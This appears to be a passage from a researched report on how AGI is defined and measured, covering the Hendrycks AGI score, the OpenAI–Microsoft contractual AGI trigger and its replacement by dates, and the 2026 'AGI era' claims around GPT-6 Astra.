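Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, still placed systems of about 2024 at the Emerging level. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also objected that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality instead. A program that handles half of all cognitive tasks is much more general than a chess engine, but the scheme has no category between narrow and general.

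### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, goes further and produces a number. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it uses Marcus's iPhone example to reject the reported $100 billion definition. Marcus helped write the paper, so his objection is to the measure chosen in that definition rather than to the idea of measuring AGI.

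The paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. A standard list based on the theory contains 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and his colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived their ten from the rest. Each is worth ten points, and AGI requires all 100. The paper scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025:

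| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
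| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The paper divides each ability into narrower skills. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got two of the four points for induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, and none for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule only from being told whether each attempt was right. Both models scored zero on memory storage, which is tested with questions about earlier conversations, such as how the draft novel that the user shared yesterday ended. Both also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, a skill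 the paper illustrates with a question about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place.

The paper describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting fixed questions, so anyone can test a system with the best material available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers. The paper accepts that two graders can reach different totals as a result. That would be a serious weakness in a contract worth billions of dollars, because OpenAI and Microsoft would each hire their own grader.

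The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. According to the paper, a score of 100 percent represents mastery of everything it tests, not just a college degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short, and Legg made a similar complaint about definitions that most humans would fail.

### Objections to the score

Equal weighting has drawn the most direct criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the approach a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but says it still treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90 percent on speed would gain nine points toward AGI even if it retained nothing between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. The paper Reynolds criticizes concedes much of this. It says that a system with a total of 90 percent and no long-term memory storage would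 have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends reporting all ten scores along with the total.

The problem comes from adding up the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which gives GPT-5's total as 58 percent, notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a strength can make up for a weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would not allow this, but a single zero would bring the total to zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie despite the large difference between them. Any single number involves a choice like this, which affects how close AGI appears to be.

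Construct validity is a deeper difficulty. A person who can repeat a long string of digits probably has a good working memory in other respects, but a computer can store millions of digits without being able to do anything else. Aguilera Briones rates the paper highly for testability, but argues that a century of experience with human tests does not establish that the adapted versions measure the same property in machines. *Position* gave a similar warning in 2023. A milder form of Marcus's objection to the profit test can therefore be made against a test he helped write, since a high score might also come from something other than general intelligence.

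The two cognitive definitions also disagree about shortcuts. *A Definition of AGI* treats it as a weakness when a model makes up for poor long-term memory by rereading a huge amount of text or searching a database. *Position* holds that only what a system can do should count, not how it does it. If an AI assistant answers every question about last month's meetings by searching its notes, *Position* gives no reason to mark it down. Hendrycks and his colleagues would see a possible lack of real memory, masked by the use of notes.

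*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the levels, lists ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. It does not add up the scores. According to Kahn, a system would have to match the median adult on all ten faculties to count as AGI, so excellent mathematics could not make up for a lack of memory. The tests were still incomplete, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones covering the five faculties that existing benchmarks measured worst.

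Newer totals on the Hendrycks scale are hard to find. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from the 2025 paper. GPT-5, which scored 57 percent, was released in August 2025, so its score is weak evidence of how the systems of late 2026 would do.

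## What the episode shows about AGI claims and thresholds

OpenAI is not known to have declared AGI under any version of its contract with Microsoft. Within 16 months of The Information's report, the two companies replaced their test for AGI and then dropped it. About four months later, OpenAI's president announced "the AGI era", when the contract no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

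### How the trigger changed

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). Ordinary shares have no maximum return, so the profit cap behind the $100 billion figure no longer had a purpose.

OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. If the panel did so, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030.

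AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest models. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that OpenAI built after reaching AGI. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to observe limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as significantly above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably restricted Microsoft very little at first.

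The companies did not publish a definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or the names of its members, so the public had no way to check a verdict. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* concluded that the companies with the most at stake were still deciding whether AGI had been reached. But OpenAI and Microsoft wanted opposite answers, and a panel acceptable to both could have been fair to both, as private arbitrators often are. It is unclear whether Microsoft had a say in choosing the experts.

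In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They still did not disclose the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it included a profit figure.

Two months later, the companies replaced the panel with dates. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives that percentage as 20. Microsoft kept its license to models and products through 2032, but the license was no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm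 that analyzes Microsoft, took the wording to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and OpenAI's president later confirmed that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract. The announcement also does not mention OpenAI's research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's access to them still ends in 2030.

The dates gave both companies certainty, but they don't do what OpenAI originally wanted from the clause in 2019, which was to keep AGI out of a commercial license. Under the April terms, if OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it like any other OpenAI model until the end of 2032. The main protection left is that OpenAI can also offer it to other companies.

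### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Who gains from a yes | Who gains from a no | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board's verdict | OpenAI's board | Its own reading of the charter definition | OpenAI | Microsoft | Interpret "most" work loosely |
| Profit figure | OpenAI's board, unless Microsoft has reasonable grounds to object | Profit forecasts | OpenAI | Microsoft | Make an optimistic forecast, or dispute every forecast |
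| Expert panel | The panel, after OpenAI declares AGI | Not disclosed | Mostly OpenAI | Mostly Microsoft | Choose sympathetic experts, or time the declaration |
| Calendar date | Nobody | The date | OpenAI, once the date passes | Microsoft, until then | Move revenue or releases past the date |

A lot of money could have depended on the panel's decision. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 percent of it, a decision confirming AGI would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year. Microsoft would also have gained a little, because the limits on its computing power applied only until OpenAI declared AGI. Only OpenAI could start the process, so if it preferred to keep the existing terms for another year, it could choose not to declare AGI, however capable its models were.

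A date is much harder to manipulate, though OpenAI could still offer customers a discount for paying in 2031 instead of 2030, or hold back a powerful model until January 2033. Holding back a model for long would probably cost OpenAI more in lost customers than it gained. The larger weakness of a date is that it has no connection with what AI can do. That doesn't matter much for settling payments, but it would matter a great deal if the purpose were to keep a dangerous or very powerful system under special control.

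### "The AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing beforehand, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's report, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

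Brockman was not quite consistent about whether AGI had arrived. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he also said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the model before it or the one after it. The second remark is a forecast about public opinion, and it would hold even if Astra fell short.

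Sam Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In July he had told the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was very close and that the earlier model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, Long Yue reported for Wallstreetcn. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because calling a model near the threshold assumes that the threshold is well defined.

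A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that it was his second such declaration that year. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. Huang's interest in selling chips is a reason to ask for evidence that does not depend on his judgment, though it doesn't make him wrong.

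Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, and with which tools. Johnson doesn't think Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. That is a reason to withhold a verdict, so it also counts against confidently saying that Astra isn't AGI.

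### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. A week after the launch, it compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It stressed that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96 percent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. The foundation nevertheless said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

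If a contract had required 80 percent on this ARC test for AGI, the same model, Astra, would have failed with one connection and passed with the other. OpenAI could argue that a person also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, while Microsoft could argue that the parties had agreed to test the model alone. An agreement would need to specify whether "the system" includes the software around the model.

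Other results were more mixed:

- 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems
- 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use
- 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam
- 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line
- 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, with the help of tools
- 41.4 percent on AutomationBench

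These percentages are not on the same scale, because 60 percent on one test may be far above what most people could manage, while 90 percent on another may be poor. Their average would be a weak measure of how close Astra is to the human level. OpenAI also reported that Astra was faster, taking about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 percent.

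For some older proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form a computer could check and verified it. This is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra should get credit only for the checking.

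### Marcus's response and the ten tasks

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) called the system "pretty impressive" and probably a genuine advance. Astra built symbolic models (explicit written records of objects and rules) of the environments it explored, and Marcus felt vindicated because he had argued for such models for years. But he wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also challenged OpenAI to try Astra on the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

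That tally comes from one of the two bettors, not from the judges, and mathematics has moved quickly since September. When OpenAI released a large set of new results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system behind them could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might not generalize at all outside mathematics. He couldn't tell which because OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods.

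In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reported that the proof was verified by the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and its library mathlib. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it for months.

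This argument proves less than Marcus suggests. Human mathematicians have general intelligence, and they also need collaborators. Needing guidance does count against a system under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", but Marcus's own definition does not mention autonomy.

His other argument is stronger. Claude and Alpöge could rely on Lean and on more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it, and no such resource exists for running a business or treating a patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Zvi quotes, instead expects the methods to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI itself. The two disagree about how much valuable work has answers that a machine can check.

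These results are relevant to two tasks in the bet. One is making Nobel-caliber discoveries with "little or no human involvement". The Riemann proof seems to fail that condition because Alpöge was so closely involved. The other is translating existing proofs into a form that a computer can check. In an added clarification, Marcus and Brundage suggested testing an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to succeed on all of them. Astra's work on Navier–Stokes makes success look much more plausible, but it covered only one proof.

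### Astra under the old contract

If the terms Levy described had still been in force in September 2026, OpenAI's board would first have had to declare that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

To show this, OpenAI would need a list of paid occupations, a way to weight them, and comparisons between Astra and competent workers in each. The published benchmarks sample a few kinds of computer work. Brockman emphasized that Astra could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed, which covers part of many office jobs but not nursing, construction or cooking. If physical work counts, Astra would have a hard time reaching "most". If it doesn't, the board might have had an arguable but unproven case. Brockman's personal opinion could not have replaced the board's decision.

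The board would then have had to declare sufficient AGI, based on evidence that Astra could generate about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's latest reported finances would not have shown whether Astra could do so. In October 2026, the company's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, according to a TechCrunch report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That figure is for revenue, not profit, and covers the whole company.

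OpenAI could still have made the $100 billion target sound easy to reach. It had about a billion users, so it needed an average profit of $100 per user. The contract is not known to have set a deadline, and over ten years that would be $10 per user per year.

Microsoft could have replied by pointing to the missed projections. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI forecasts a profit of $25 billion a year from Astra, enough to reach $100 billion in four years. If revenue then falls short by $20 billion a year and costs stay the same, profit is $5 billion a year, and reaching $100 billion takes 20 years. A shortfall that large would have given Microsoft reasonable grounds to object.

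OpenAI could have shown that Astra was highly capable and had a huge potential market but, from what is public, not that it met either condition. Claiming that it did would probably have led to a lawsuit, and by April 2026 both companies had good reason to prefer dates to conditions like these.

### What an AGI claim has to name

Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to a panel, and a rejection would have been embarrassing. By September, there was no longer a panel to review such a claim, so Brockman and Huang risked little by speaking loosely.

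An AGI claim can be assessed only if it names a definition, a test, a judge and a consequence. Without a definition and a test, nobody can tell what would make the claim false. Without a judge, each side can grade the evidence for itself. The consequence determines how certain the judge should be and who would benefit from a mistake. For example, a judge can accept weaker evidence when the result is a charity donation than when it is the loss of a license worth billions.

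The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a definition, a test, a judge and a consequence, although success counts as strong evidence of generality rather than a definition of it. *A Definition of AGI* supplies a definition and tests but no judge or consequence. That is reasonable for a scientific paper, but someone who wanted to use its score in a contract would have to add both. The 2019 contract had a definition, a judge and a serious consequence, but no test.

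This also answers part of Johnson's objection. To assess a claim, people don't need to agree on what AGI means. "Astra can do eight of the ten tasks" is true or false even for people who think the tasks have little to do with general intelligence.

### Capability thresholds and the charter

AI companies' safety policies mostly avoid having to define AGI by setting thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold in the first area if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the "Critical" threshold, it needs safeguards during development as well.

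The safeguards would apply to a model that crossed the biology threshold even if it were very bad at accounting. Waiting for AGI before applying them would be a mistake, because a system can be dangerous long before it is good at most paid work. The thresholds also link each ability to a relevant response, whereas the AGI clause would have changed a whole commercial relationship at once.

The thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework have weaknesses too. "Meaningful help" needs interpretation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI under the AGI clause, but crossing a threshold in the safety framework brings costs and delays, so the company has a reason to find that a model falls just short. Outside evaluators would help with both the interpretation and the incentive.

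OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its 2018 charter still uses AGI as a trigger. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

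The promise defines AGI and carries a very large consequence, but it includes no test, and only OpenAI judges whether the definition has been met. The promise also gives Brockman's claim practical consequences. If Astra is AGI, OpenAI got there first and the promise no longer applies. If it isn't, a rival such as Anthropic could still come close to AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to help it.
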